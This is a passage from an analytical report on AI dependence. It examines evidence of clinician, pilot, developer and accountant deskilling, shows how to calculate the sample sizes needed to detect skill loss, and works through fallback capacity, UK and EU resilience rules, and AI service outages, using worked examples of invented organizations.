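The Polish test is more relevant, though, for a hospital worried about outages. An outage comes without warning to doctors who used the AI the day before and expect it back the next day. The Norwegian trial is closer to what would happen if a hospital canceled its AI contract. Results from the Norwegian doctors' first week without AI would help, but six experienced doctors doing ten procedures each would provide only 60 procedures, far too few to detect a dip in performance.

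A third study complicates the timing explanation. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura et al., 2025) covers three years at a Japanese center that had AI in half of its endoscopy rooms. As in Poland, the center was still using AI elsewhere when the study measured procedures without it. But detection in the rooms without AI didn't decline. Doctors whose detection rate started at 25% or more kept improving, and the others showed no significant change. The analysis covered 4,712 matched procedures by 53 endoscopists, according to the *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026).

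Ordinary learning over three years could hide a modest loss of skill, as Pedersen and colleagues point out, and the Japanese study also had no group of doctors without access to AI. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on the results, notes that the research team included developers of the AI system. The editorial calls the findings reassuring and contrasts them with those from Poland, but it misdescribes the Polish study. All the endoscopists there were experienced and their centers were still using the AI, whereas the editorial says detection fell after the AI was withdrawn, especially among less experienced endoscopists.

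Together, the three studies make a large and permanent loss of skill among experienced endoscopists unlikely. A small loss is still possible, as is a larger one that lasts only while the AI is in regular use. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) likewise treats the Polish finding as a "signal", meaning a result that rests on a single study or a design open to confounding. Sánchez appraised nine studies in detail, including the Polish one but not the Norwegian one.

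### How many procedures it takes

A clinic that wanted to run its own check would need a surprising amount of data. The usual convention is to accept a 5% chance of a false alarm and to want an 80% chance of detecting a real fall. The number of procedures needed in each period is then approximately

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the detection rates before and after. For a fall from 28% to 22%:

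*n* = 7.85 × (0.2016 + 0.1716) ÷ 0.0036 ≈ 814

To detect a fall from 28% to 22%, the clinic needs about 800 procedures performed without AI before it introduces AI and another 800 performed without AI afterward. To detect a fall from 28% to 25%, it needs about 3,400 in each period, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the number needed. If the six-point fall is measured relative to a similar clinic that doesn't use AI, each clinic would need about 1,700 procedures per period, or 6,800 altogether.

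By this standard the Polish study was slightly too small, and Budzyń and colleagues list the lack of a sample-size calculation among its limitations. With 795 and 648 procedures, only an observed fall of about 4.5 points or more would be statistically significant. If the true fall were three points, the study could have reached significance only by overestimating the fall.

For the Norwegian trial, Pedersen and colleagues calculated that they needed 688 procedures per phase in each experience group to detect a rise from 30% to 35%. The formula gives about 1,370, so 688 would be enough only if they pooled the two groups, but they reported them separately. The experienced doctors did more than 1,000 procedures per phase, which gave the trial roughly a nine-in-ten chance of detecting a lasting six-point fall in that group, but only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a three-point fall.

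#### Why one doctor can't be scored

Collecting enough procedures would take far longer for an individual doctor than for a center. The Polish endoscopists averaged 42 unassisted procedures each in three months. At that pace, one doctor would need almost five years to reach a baseline of 814 and almost five more to complete the comparison. A center the size of the Polish ones, with about 200 procedures in three months, would need a year for the baseline and another for the comparison. By then it might have different staff, different patients and a new version of the AI.

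Pedersen and colleagues published the counts for each doctor, so it is possible to see what happens when someone tries anyway. These are the six experienced endoscopists, with approximate intervals calculated from the counts:

| Endoscopist | Before AI | After AI | Change in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 78 of 216 (36%) | 74 of 260 (28%) | −8 (−16 to +1) |
| B | 31 of 83 (37%) | 41 of 107 (38%) | +1 (−13 to +15) |
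| C | 11 of 95 (12%) | 11 of 117 (9%) | −2 (−11 to +6) |
| D | 93 of 325 (29%) | 64 of 255 (25%) | −4 (−11 to +4) |
| E | 13 of 91 (14%) | 13 of 47 (28%) | +13 (−1 to +28) |
| F | 78 of 265 (29%) | 81 of 259 (31%) | +2 (−6 to +10) |

Every interval includes zero, and all except E's also include a fall of six points, so the percentages alone are not a good reason to send A for retraining or ask E to teach the others. Pedersen and colleagues describe three of the six as "deskilled" and three as "upskilled", about the split we would expect if nothing had changed and the rates were varying by chance.

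The gaps between doctors are much wider than the changes over time. Before the AI arrived, B found a polyp in 37% of procedures and C in 12%. Part of that difference may come from differences between their patients. Even so, a clinic worried about missed growths could probably learn more by finding out why C's rate is so low than by looking for an effect of AI on any of the six doctors.

A small clinic that finds no significant fall in its own figures therefore hasn't shown that its staff have kept their skills. With 100 procedures in each period, it would have only about a one-in-six chance of detecting a drop from 28% to 22%. If a regulator asked clinics to report skill loss, most small ones could truthfully say they had found none, but their answers would be very weak evidence that skills had not declined.

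### Testing people on the same cases

Skill is hard to measure in colonoscopy because nobody knows how many adenomas a patient had, and the endoscopist removes the ones they find. By contrast, a hospital can give a radiologist the same X-rays or scans twice, years apart, so a change in patients can't explain a change in the result.

Suppose Fir collects X-rays with known fractures and has a radiologist read them without AI before the system arrives and again two years later. She catches 80% of the fractures the first time and 74% the second. Of all the fractures, she catches 10% only the first time and 4% only the second. About 300 fractures would be enough to detect that fall in one person. Fir would have to mix in normal X-rays to make sure that she hadn't just become less willing to call anything a fracture. As with planted errors, she might do better than on a busy night because she would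 know it was a test.

*Shifts in Pulmonary Nodule Detection After Stopping AI Assistance* applies a repeated-measures design to lung nodules, small spots on a chest scan that are sometimes cancer. It uses 980 CT examinations that three senior radiologists first interpreted before AI was introduced. Those early readings provide a baseline that most hospitals lack, but with only three radiologists, one unusual reader can shift the average a lot.

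Studies in other specialties have mostly measured how much clinicians worry about losing skills. *Artificial Intelligence-Induced Deskilling in Interventional Pulmonology* surveys lung specialists about how they perceive the risk, and Lenharo reports a survey in which 77% of US physicians and 70% of nurses feared losing skills through over-reliance on AI. Such surveys can't replace a test of performance, because clinicians can overestimate or underestimate how much skill they have lost.

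van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals audit performance with and without AI as two separate indicators, and schedule periods of routine work or simulation with the AI switched off. The audit makes sense for a group of hospitals that can pool their figures. The case for AI-off periods is less certain. The Polish centers already had them, since their endoscopists did nearly half of their procedures without AI in the second period. If the fall there was real, it happened in spite of regular unaided practice. Switching the AI off may then not be enough unless the doctors also get feedback on what they missed, which the colonoscopy itself can't give them.

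## Skill loss in aviation, software and accounting

Airline pilots are easier to test than endoscopists, because a simulator can give every pilot the same flight and record how far each one strays from it. They have also worked with automation for decades. Studies of pilots are therefore better evidence of which skills fade than the medical studies, although the pilot studies also usually lack a baseline from before automation.

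### What pilots keep and what they lose

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots from US airlines for about five hours in a NASA simulator. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 flight hours, mostly in highly automated aircraft. Each flew with a copilot who carried out instructions but offered no advice.

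The 16 pilots flew a programmed route first with the autopilot, then by hand with a flight director (a display that shows the pilot which way to steer), and then by hand with only the basic instruments. Only two said they ever practiced flying without either aid, but all 16 did it well as a group. While approaching the airport area without the aids, they went off course on one of 48 assignments and missed five of 48 altitudes by more than 300 feet. They missed one altitude with the autopilot, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

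The pilots missed more assigned speeds with partial automation in one phase of flight, when they had to abandon a landing and climb away. They missed 12 of 32 with the flight director and automatic throttle, and two of 32 when flying from the basic instruments.

Casner and colleagues then took away the navigation computer, so the pilots had to navigate by radio beacons and paper charts. All of them had trained on this method, but none still practiced it.

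| Task without the navigation computer | Pilots who made a significant error |
|---|---|
| Tune in the radio beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Fly to the beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Stay above the minimum altitude for landing | 3 of 16 |
| Set the final approach course | 4 of 16 |
| Fly the published heading after abandoning the landing | 6 of 16 |
| Find the point at which to abandon the landing | 7 of 16 |

Only one pilot completed the exercise without a significant error. The others mostly remembered how to work the equipment but lost track of where the plane was and what they had to do next. "You have to build that picture, rely on it, and update it," Casner told Inside Science.

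Finally, the researchers secretly disabled the system that warns of faulty instruments and introduced three faults. Nearly every pilot remarked that something was wrong, but fewer worked out what it was or avoided the consequences. When an altimeter lagged, 12 of the 16 pilots followed it until they were more than 300 feet off their assigned altitude, although the cockpit had other altimeters that worked. When every airspeed reading was false, 15 came close enough to a stall to set off the stall warning, and eight set it off at least four times.

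About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots what they were thinking about. Those whose thoughts wandered more from the flight tended to make more navigation errors, with a correlation of 0.56. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots may keep their thinking skills if they actively follow what the automation is doing. That is plausible, but with only 16 pilots the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8. Some people may also be inattentive, and navigate badly, for reasons unrelated to automation.

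Nobody had given these pilots the same test earlier in their careers, so the results don't prove that they had ever navigated better. Part of the evidence for skill loss comes from a 1971 experiment that Casner and colleagues describe. Researchers trained pilots to proficiency, stopped them from flying for four months and tested them again. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls, but they had become significantly worse at recalling procedures, doing mental calculations and picturing the aircraft's position.

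#### How much hand skills fade

*Flying the Needles* (2016), by Haslbeck and Hoermann, found clearer signs that manual flying skills had eroded. It tested 126 randomly selected airline pilots on an instrument approach flown by hand without a flight director. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month, performed worse than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted performance significantly better than total flying experience or time since flight school did.

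A smaller study from the same research group suggests how large the gap is. *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots* (Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, 2014) compared 27 long-haul captains with 30 short-haul first officers at one European airline. The captains averaged about 15,000 flight hours but had made an average of 3.4 landings in the past 30 days. The first officers averaged about 3,400 hours and 16.6 landings.

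Near the end of a simulated flight the autopilot cut out, and the pilots had to land by hand. Seven captains (26%) and two first officers (7%) strayed further from the approach path than licensing standards allow. A gap that wide would arise by chance about 7% of the time. But the captains' typical deviation was more than twice the first officers', a difference very unlikely to be due to chance.

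Besides lack of practice, possible causes include age and the weight of the plane. The captains were 20 years older on average, and their simulator represented a plane more than four times as heavy. *Flying the Needles* partly addresses these differences by including captains and first officers from both fleets, and fleet type still predicted performance best.

These results conflict less with Casner's than they seem to. Casner and colleagues counted only errors large enough to matter in practice, and they also described their pilots' hand-flying skills as somewhat rusty. Their pilots were volunteers, who may have been more confident than most, whereas the European airline assigned nearly all of its pilots to the experiment. A pilot can land safely despite flying less precisely than before, but precise handling does little to help if the pilot flies the wrong heading after abandoning a landing.

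For most organizations that use AI, pilots' thinking skills are probably a closer comparison than their manual skills. Birch's clerks have no controls to handle, but they could lose the ability to keep the facts of a claim in mind and notice when the proposed payment doesn't fit them.

### Rules for manual practice

*Qualification, Service, and Use of Crewmembers and Aircraft Dispatchers* (2013), a US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) rule, increased the emphasis on manual handling in airline pilots' training. Under the current regulations, published online in the eCFR, pilots must train in an advanced simulator on maneuvers including manually flown departures and arrivals, slow flight and loss of reliable airspeed. They must have completed recurrent training within the past 24 months.

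Manual practice on ordinary flights is mostly covered by non-binding guidance. The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022) recommends that airlines encourage pilots to fly by hand when conditions allow, at times for an entire departure or arrival. It advises against quotas, such as ten hours a month, unless scientific evidence supports them.

European regulators are more cautious about manual practice. *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025), a bulletin from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), encourages it but doesn't require it. EASA found that some airlines tell pilots to use full automation at all times except takeoff and landing, while others encourage them to switch it off whenever possible below a certain altitude. EASA calls for a careful assessment of when pilots should practice on passenger flights, and asks airlines to monitor whether manual flying leads to larger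 deviations. Practicing on real flights carries its own safety risk, as would switching off Fir's AI while radiologists read real patients' X-rays.

### Developers who learn with AI

In software, the best evidence concerns people who never learned a skill in the first place. For *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 developers, more than half of whom had at least seven years of coding experience. None had used Trio, a library (a package of ready-made code) for programs that do several things at once. A randomly chosen half of the developers got an AI assistant that could write complete solutions. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two programming tasks with Trio, then took a quiz without AI.

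The developers with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the others 67%, according to PPC Land's *AI coding tools could be stealing tomorrow's expertise while boosting today's productivity*. Shen and Tamkin report a slightly smaller difference of 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. Because the sample was small, the true difference could be from about one to seven quiz points. The group with AI was not significantly faster, partly because some participants spent a long time writing questions to the assistant.

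The biggest gap was in debugging, or finding and fixing errors in code. The typical participant without AI had to resolve three errors during the tasks, compared with one for the typical participant with AI. Shen and Tamkin think this practice explains much of the difference in learning. If they are right, an assistant that prevents beginners' mistakes could also leave them less able to recognize mistakes the assistant makes.

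#### Patterns of use

Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings and identified six ways of using the AI:

| How people used the AI | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Asked a question or two, then gradually handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Repeatedly asked it to fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |
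| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |

The 12 people in the last three rows averaged about 69%, roughly the same as those who had no AI. The other 12 averaged 33%. Shen and Tamkin randomly assigned who had access to the AI, but participants chose how to use it. Those who asked about concepts may have been more curious or more capable to begin with, so telling the others to copy them might not close the gap.

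The table also gives reason not to use the amount of AI-written code as an indicator of learning. The groups in the first and last rows both let the AI write their code, but they scored 39% and 86%, though one group had only four people and the other only two. People who retyped the AI's code by hand scored about the same as those who pasted it.

#### From slower learning to lost capacity

The trial measured skill formation over about an hour. It can't show whether experienced developers lose skills they already have, or whether participants who used AI would have caught up after a month with Trio.

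An organization can lose capacity even if none of its employees gets worse. Suppose a software team of 100 replaces 15 people, chosen at random, every year. After five years, about 44 of the original members remain (100 × 0.85⁵). If the newcomers learn to produce code with AI but not to debug it, the team's ability to work unaided will fall more than tests of the original members would show. Casner and colleagues found that pilots' hand-flying skills last, but they note that this assumes pilots first master those skills, and that shorter initial training could invalidate the finding.

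Much of what researchers know about experienced developers comes from testimony. Bodkin and colleagues quote an OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". This is good evidence that he practices less, but it doesn't establish that he has lost the ability to read code. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) examines practice habits and finds differences between cohorts that are consistent with AI use. Its tests count against some other explanations, including differences in existing skill, but don't establish that AI caused the differences in habits.

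A drop in performance after people lose access to AI can also be mistaken for skill loss. Shen and Tamkin cite research in which AI helped non-technical consultants with data science, but the improvement disappeared when they lost access. The consultants may have been no worse at data science than before they used AI.

### An accounting firm that withdrew its software

A loss of skill can stay hidden for years if the automation keeps working. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues studied an accounting firm that withdrew an automated system and then found that its staff could no longer do the task themselves. Frimpong cites their 2018 paper when criticizing the belief that an organization's abilities return naturally once it removes an AI system. The people who had the skill may have left, and those who remain may no longer trust their own judgment.

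*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila et al., 2023) describes how relying on the software made people complacent. They paid less attention to what it was doing, to maintaining their own competence and to checking the results. As their skills declined, they had more reason to rely on the software. Neither staff nor managers acknowledged the problem.

Hazel, an invented accounting firm, could go through the same process without anyone making an obvious mistake. Its software calculates how much value clients' buildings and machines lose each year. At first, the accountants check every figure against their own. They almost never find a difference, so they start checking one in ten, then none. Several of them leave, and their replacements learn only how to operate the software. After five years, 99% of Hazel's figures are still right, clients are happy and staff get good performance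 reviews. But the 99% now measures only the software's accuracy. Without the software, the staff might get 60% right, and Hazel's records wouldn't show this.

A single case can establish that such a loss is possible and suggest how it happens, but it can't show how common the problem is. Researchers are more likely to write about a firm that lost a skill than about one that withdrew its software and carried on as usual. But most firms with a hidden loss may never find out, because they never withdraw the software. The first bias makes skill loss look more common than it is, the second makes it look less common, and nobody knows which is larger.

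### When losing a skill is rational

Automation can be worth having even if it weakens skills. EASA, for instance, credits it with a substantial improvement in overall flight safety. Practising a skill also takes time that people could spend on something more useful. Few people worry that calculators have made them worse at long division, a comparison that developers make in *The Evolution of Information Seeking in Software Development* (2024).

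The argument works for calculators because they are rarely wrong, a broken one is obvious, and almost everyone has a phone that can replace it. People also keep the part of the skill they still need. Someone who multiplies 48 by 21 and gets 10,080 should notice that the answer is ten times too big, even if they couldn't work it out on paper.

For a tool that makes mistakes, the yearly value of staying in practice has two parts:

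Value of practice = (chance of losing the tool × extra cost if nobody can do the work) + (number of errors by the tool × extra share that practiced staff catch × cost per error)

Suppose unaided practice would cost Hazel $60,000 a year in staff time. Each year there is a 10% chance that Hazel loses the software, and being unable to do the work would then cost it $300,000. Keeping staff able to work without the software is therefore worth $30,000 a year, which is less than the practice costs. Suppose the software also gets 20 clients' figures wrong each year, at $5,000 per error, and practiced staff would catch an extra 60% of these errors, or 12 a year. Catching them would save another $60,000, bringing the total benefit to $90,000 and justifying the practice.

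If the software improved until it made only two errors a year, the total would drop to $36,000 and Hazel could reasonably let its staff lose the skill. But Hazel has to know the number of errors to make this choice. If its staff can no longer recognize errors, it may count two when there are 20. A firm should therefore measure how reliable its tool is while it still has people who can check, or get the figures from an outsider who can.

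The calculation also includes only Hazel's costs. If clients pay for most of the errors, Hazel could save money by dropping the practice even though doing so leaves people worse off overall. The harm from bad decisions by a hospital or public agency can fall almost entirely on other people.

How often a skill is used is a poor guide to whether it is worth keeping. MITRE's *The Doing* (2021), a review of research on skill retention, notes that soldiers must stay prepared for some tasks they may never perform for real. A pilot may never lose all airspeed readings, but would have no time to relearn anything if it happened. Hazel might have weeks to relearn a skill before its clients' accounts were due.

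### Indicators of skill

An organization that decides to keep a skill needs to check whether it has succeeded. Staff may overrate their own ability, so asking them is the easiest check but may be unreliable. Haslbeck and colleagues cite a 2008 study by Gillen in which pilots rated their manual flying higher than their simulator performance justified, and flew below certification standards.

A group's self-reports may correctly show the direction of an effect on skill, even if they can't measure how much anyone has lost. In Shen and Tamkin's trial, the developers without AI said they had learned more, and they scored higher on the quiz. Some of those who used AI said they had been "lazy" or still had gaps in their understanding.

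Questionnaires about dependence are a weaker substitute for skill tests. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (Milton, Ajmani and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 290 people aged 18 to 25 who used AI chatbots at least weekly. Of these, 74 agreed that they were dependent on AI, but the overall scores of those 74 on existing dependence scales were on the "disagree" side, like everyone else's. One participant reported that their coding skills had begun to atrophy as they spent more time reviewing code and less time writing it. The survey didn't test anyone's skills, so it can't show whether the participants or the scales were closer to the truth.

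Hours of unaided practice are a better indicator if an organization counts recent hours rather than total experience. The European captains had far more total experience than the first officers, but the first officers were ahead on recent landings and performed better in the simulator. Haslbeck and colleagues also cite a 2009 study by Ebbatson in which flying in the weeks before a test affected performance more than total career hours did.

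The practice also has to exercise the skill it is meant to maintain. Casner and colleagues doubt that flying by hand with a flight director keeps pilots good at scanning their instruments, because the display shows them what to do. Seven of their pilots said they at least sometimes practiced handling puzzling instrument readings in training, but they handled the faults no better than the other pilots. Casner and colleagues suggest that training may cover only a few familiar failures. Similarly, an accountant who spends two hours a week approving correct figures without the software's help gets little practice at finding wrong ones. The colonoscopy results do not establish whether regular unaided work is enough to prevent a decline.

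Periodic unaided tests measure skill most directly, but people can prepare for a test they know. The FAA warns that pilots know many of the required hand-flying exercises so well that the exercises may not reveal their underlying skill, and it recommends adding unexpected scenarios. The European pilots had four simulator sessions a year, but nine of the 57 still missed licensing standards when the autopilot cut out. A good test for Hazel would include an unusual asset and a few wrong figures as well as routine calculations.

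An organization that tests employees without AI also has to check that they aren't using it. In one of Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. After clearer warnings, about 25% still did. Shen and Tamkin then moved to another recruitment platform and used screen recordings to check. Employees who fear for their jobs would have more reason to cheat than these paid participants, so an organization may get more accurate results if a poor score leads to training rather than dismissal.

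An average score can hide the staff who fall below the required standard, so an organization should report their share as well. Haslbeck and colleagues found that the captains' performance varied widely, and most of them stayed within the licensing limits. In a small organization, the share below the standard will be imprecise. If Fir tested 20 radiologists and four failed, the failure rate would be 20%, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about 6% to 44%. Fir could still use the test to decide which four needed more practice if it included enough X-rays to score each radiologist accurately.

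## Fallback capacity: whether work continues without the AI

Even if every accountant at Hazel could pass a test without the firm's software, the firm might employ too few of them to work without it. To measure its fallback capacity, an organization has to find out how many cases its staff can process without the AI, how many of those they get right, and how long they can keep going.

### How a backlog grows and clears

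Larch, an invented benefits office, has to process 1,000 cases a day. It normally uses an AI system for all of them, but its caseworkers can process 300 a day by hand. Larch has set its limit for the backlog at 2,100 cases. This limit is its impact tolerance, the longest or largest disruption to a service that an organization has decided it can accept.

When the AI goes down, the backlog grows by 700 cases a day:

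Days until the limit = backlog limit ÷ (cases arriving per day − cases done by hand per day) = 2,100 ÷ (1,000 − 300) = 3

Larch reaches its limit at the end of the third day and exceeds it on the fourth. If the AI returns at the end of the third day, the office can process 1,200 cases a day. That leaves 200 a day for the backlog, so clearing it takes 10.5 days. A second outage during those days would be more dangerous than the first. If the AI failed again after four days, 1,300 cases would still be waiting, and Larch would reach its limit in little more than a day.

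| Cases done by hand per day | Days until the limit | Days to clear the backlog from a three-day outage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.1 | 15 |
| 300 | 3 | 10.5 |
| 650 | 6 | 5.3 |
| 1,000 | Never | 0 |

By doing 30% of the work by hand, Larch can last three days, less than a day longer than it could with no fallback. To last six days, the office would have to more than double its manual capacity.

The calculation treats all cases alike. Suppose 250 of each day's cases are urgent, such as claims from people who have run out of money for food. The caseworkers could handle all of those and let the rest wait, so the harm would be much smaller than the backlog suggests. But that works only if someone can pick out the urgent cases without the AI.

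The figure of 300 a day also needs an error rate and a time limit. Caseworkers who are out of practice might get 10% of their decisions wrong, or 30 a day. They might manage 300 cases a day for a week by working overtime and canceling leave, but not for two months.

### What UK and EU rules require

Financial firms in the UK already have to plan for disruptions like these. Shelby (2026), in *The AI Resilience Gap*, explains that regulators require them to identify their important business services and set an impact tolerance for each. They must also map the resources that each service depends on, and show that they could stay within the tolerance in "severe but plausible" scenarios. The transition period for these rules ended in 2025. An AI system that supports an important service counts as one of its resources, although the rules aren't specific to AI.

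If Larch were a regulated firm, its map would include the AI model, the supplier's servers, the office's login system and the caseworkers who can still decide cases by hand. Drawing the map could show that the fallback shares a weakness with the AI. For example, if caseworkers open files through the same login system as the AI, a login failure would stop both.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA, unrelated to the software research group of the same name) has required financial firms since January 2025 to manage the risks from their technology and its suppliers, test whether they can withstand disruption, and classify and report incidents. It also provides for oversight of critical technology suppliers. Shelby points out that AI that supports a financial service falls under all of these requirements.

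An impact tolerance is less useful for comparing organizations, because each organization sets its own. Larch could raise its limit from 2,100 cases to 7,000 and go through a ten-day outage without breaching it, but claimants would wait just as long. An auditor comparing Larch with another office would do better to ask both how many cases they can process without the AI.

### When the AI fails but keeps answering

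Shelby mainly argues that firms often check whether an AI system is trustworthy without checking whether they could survive its failure. A bank can have a fair, accurate and well-documented model that satisfies the EU AI Act, and still have no way to keep a service running if the supplier withdraws the model. Shelby adds that different departments tend to handle the two questions and rarely share a register.

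A tolerance measured in hours of downtime also doesn't detect what Shelby calls silent degradation, in which an AI system keeps responding on time while its answers get worse. In Shelby's example, a lender starts lending to a new group of customers, and its credit model misjudges them. The service is "continuously available and continuously wrong", but the lender's monitoring shows no fault because the model still scores every application promptly.

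At Larch, silent degradation could do more damage than an outage. Suppose an update raises the AI's error rate from 2% to 12%. Larch still processes 1,000 cases a day and has no backlog, but it makes 100 more wrong decisions daily. If it notices after 30 working days, it has 3,000 extra errors somewhere among 30,000 cases. Rechecking them all with its spare capacity of 200 cases a day would take 150 working days, compared with 10.5 to recover from a three-day outage.

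Shelby recommends that firms decide in advance how inaccurate a system can become before it counts as having failed. They would then monitor incoming cases for changes and test the system on cases with known answers. If Larch ran 100 such tests a day, the expected number of wrong answers would jump from 2 to 12, and the office would probably notice within a day. A rise from 2% to 4% would take about a week to detect.

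But old cases with known answers wouldn't reveal the problem in Shelby's credit example, because the customers have changed and the model would still get the old cases right. The lender would need people to judge a fresh sample of applications without the AI.

#### Shelby's grid

Shelby sorts AI systems by how critical they are and by what would happen if the firm lost them. A system is "substitutable" if the firm could adopt another model or supplier in time. It is "degradable" if people or a simpler system could keep a reduced service going within the impact tolerance, and "irreducible" if the firm has no workable fallback. Substitutability in the broader sense used for Birch covers both of the first two categories. The grid produces four tiers:

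| Tier | How critical | If the firm loses the AI | Recommended treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High | No workable fallback | Inform the board, plan an exit and try to make the system replaceable |
| 2 | High | Another supplier, a simpler system or people can take over | Rehearse the fallback regularly |
| 3 | Low | No workable fallback | Watch for the system becoming critical |
| 4 | Low | Another supplier can take over | Ordinary monitoring |

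A system can change tiers without any change to the AI. In one of Shelby's examples, a customer-service assistant is in Tier 2 because the firm still has a contact center with enough staff to take over. If the assistant works well, managers may be tempted to cut the contact center, and each round of cuts moves the system closer to Tier 1. Another example is a model that replaced a fixed set of rules for monitoring payments. The model is in Tier 1 if the firm has scrapped the old rules and has no other way to monitor payments.

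The grid would be hard to use as a measurement. Larch's system is degradable in a two-day outage, because 300 cases a day stays within the tolerance, but irreducible in a two-week outage if no other supplier can step in. Tier 2 also combines fallbacks that protect against different problems. If Birch can switch to a rival's model in an afternoon, its claims system belongs in Tier 2, even though it has almost nobody who could settle claims by hand. Shelby describes the grid as qualitative and suggests replacing its categories with a score for the time and effort a substitution would take.

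### Plans, exercises and switch-offs

According to Shelby, a fallback that is "documented but not resourced is not a control". Human oversight is a real fallback only if the organization has enough staff who can still do the work and who practice it often enough. Shelby calls a fallback that doesn't meet these conditions "fictional". The accounting firm that withdrew its software discovered too late that its own fallback was fictional.

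Larch could estimate its manual capacity in several ways and get a different answer each time:

| Method | What Larch does | Cases by hand per day | Days until the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written plan | Multiplies 30 caseworkers by 10 cases each | 300 | 3.0 |
| Tabletop exercise | Managers talk through an outage and realize that 10 of the 30 have left | 200 | 2.6 |
| Switch-off | The remaining 20 work without the AI and manage 6 cases each | 120 | 2.4 |

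A written plan takes the least work to produce, but it only records what someone expected at the time. A tabletop exercise is useful for exposing coordination problems. For example, two departments may be counting on the same temporary staff, or nobody may have the authority to declare an outage. But since no one processes actual cases, the exercise can't measure speed or accuracy.

A switch-off measures both, but it causes delays and possibly mistakes for real claimants. Larch could limit the harm by sending 60 randomly chosen cases a day to caseworkers without AI for a month. This would show how fast and how accurately they work, though not whether the office could cope if everyone lost the AI at the same time. The Polish endoscopy centers did something similar on their AI-off days, though not to test their fallback.

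Even a real switch-off can make the fallback look better than it is. If managers announce the date, caseworkers can prepare for it. During a short test, they can also leave the hardest cases until the AI comes back, so Larch should record which cases they completed. A switch-off only simulates an AI that has stopped working, so Larch would need a planted-error test to simulate one that keeps giving wrong answers.

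### How often AI services fail

Outages are unplanned switch-offs, and they happen often. In *AIDA*, Wu (2026) started with a registry of AI outages compiled from suppliers' status pages and other records. For January 2025 to October 2026, it includes 709 disruptions that affected developers and lasted between one hour and a day, across 17 makers of AI models. In about 14% of all hours, at least one of the 17 companies had such a disruption. The disruptions averaged about five hours at OpenAI and less than three at Anthropic, so a typical one would fall well within Larch's tolerance.

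On September 3, 2026, several services had problems at once. These are the approximate times in UTC, based on CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* and on Monitor's *Trenutek, ko so obstali ChatGPT, Claude, Grok in Gemini* (2026), an article in a Slovenian computer magazine:

| Service | Problems began | Fix or recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Claude (Anthropic) | 13:23 | 16:16 |
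| Grok (xAI) | 13:30 | 15:45 |
| ChatGPT and Codex (OpenAI) | 14:43 | 16:55 |
| Gemini (Google), from user reports | 14:45 | 15:15 |

An organization that used Claude and kept ChatGPT as a backup would have had a working service for the first 80 minutes, then problems with both for an hour and a half. CircleID reported that the suppliers had not identified a common cause, and that the big cloud companies had not reported major incidents at the time.

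A second supplier makes a total loss of service much rarer but doesn't rule it out, because outages can overlap by coincidence. In Wu's registry, OpenAI and Anthropic each had disruptions during roughly 5% to 6% of hours. If the disruptions were independent, both companies would have had problems at the same time for nearly 50 hours over the whole period.

Monitor remarked that, surprisingly, the world did not stop, but a failure of two or three hours is a weak test of fallback capacity. If Larch's AI had been down for three hours of an eight-hour day, Larch would have fallen about 260 cases behind and caught up within two days. It could recover from many such outages and still be unable to cope with one that lasted a week.

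#### Why complaints don't measure dependence

Ookla, which measures internet performance, counted disruption days for ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot from complaints that US users submitted to its Downdetector website. A day counted if one service received more than ten times its median number of daily complaints. Advanced Television's *AI risk surface has shifted* (2026) reports six such days in the first quarter of 2025, 16 in the last quarter of that year and 51 in the first quarter of 2026.

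Claude had 39 of the 51 disruption days, partly because of how Ookla calculated the threshold. Claude received almost no complaints in early 2025, when it had fewer users, which lowered its median for the whole period. As more people used Claude, an outage of the same severity would have produced more complaints and passed the threshold more easily. ChatGPT had only two disruption days in the same quarter, even though it had four of the five largest days in the data.

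Complaint counts can reveal outages that a supplier hasn't acknowledged. On September 3, Downdetector received hundreds of reports about Gemini while Google's status page showed no problem (Lyon 2026, *Vibe coders faced with frontier AI outage*). But complaint counts don't measure how much anyone depended on the service. A thousand students who can't get help with an essay might file hundreds of complaints and finish their essays anyway. If Larch's software lost its connection to the same model, 1,000 benefit cases a day might stop, and the office might not file any complaints because its IT staff would call the supplier.

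### What happens to the work

Outages and bans can serve as natural experiments because they cut off many people's access to AI at a time those people didn't choose. Researchers can compare the work these people do without AI with their usual output or with the work of people who kept access.

#### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT on April 1, 2023, over privacy concerns, and lifted the ban later that month. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared software developers in Italy with those in Austria and France, using public records from the code-sharing site GitHub. It reported that Italian developers' output fell by about 50% in the first two business days after the ban and then recovered.

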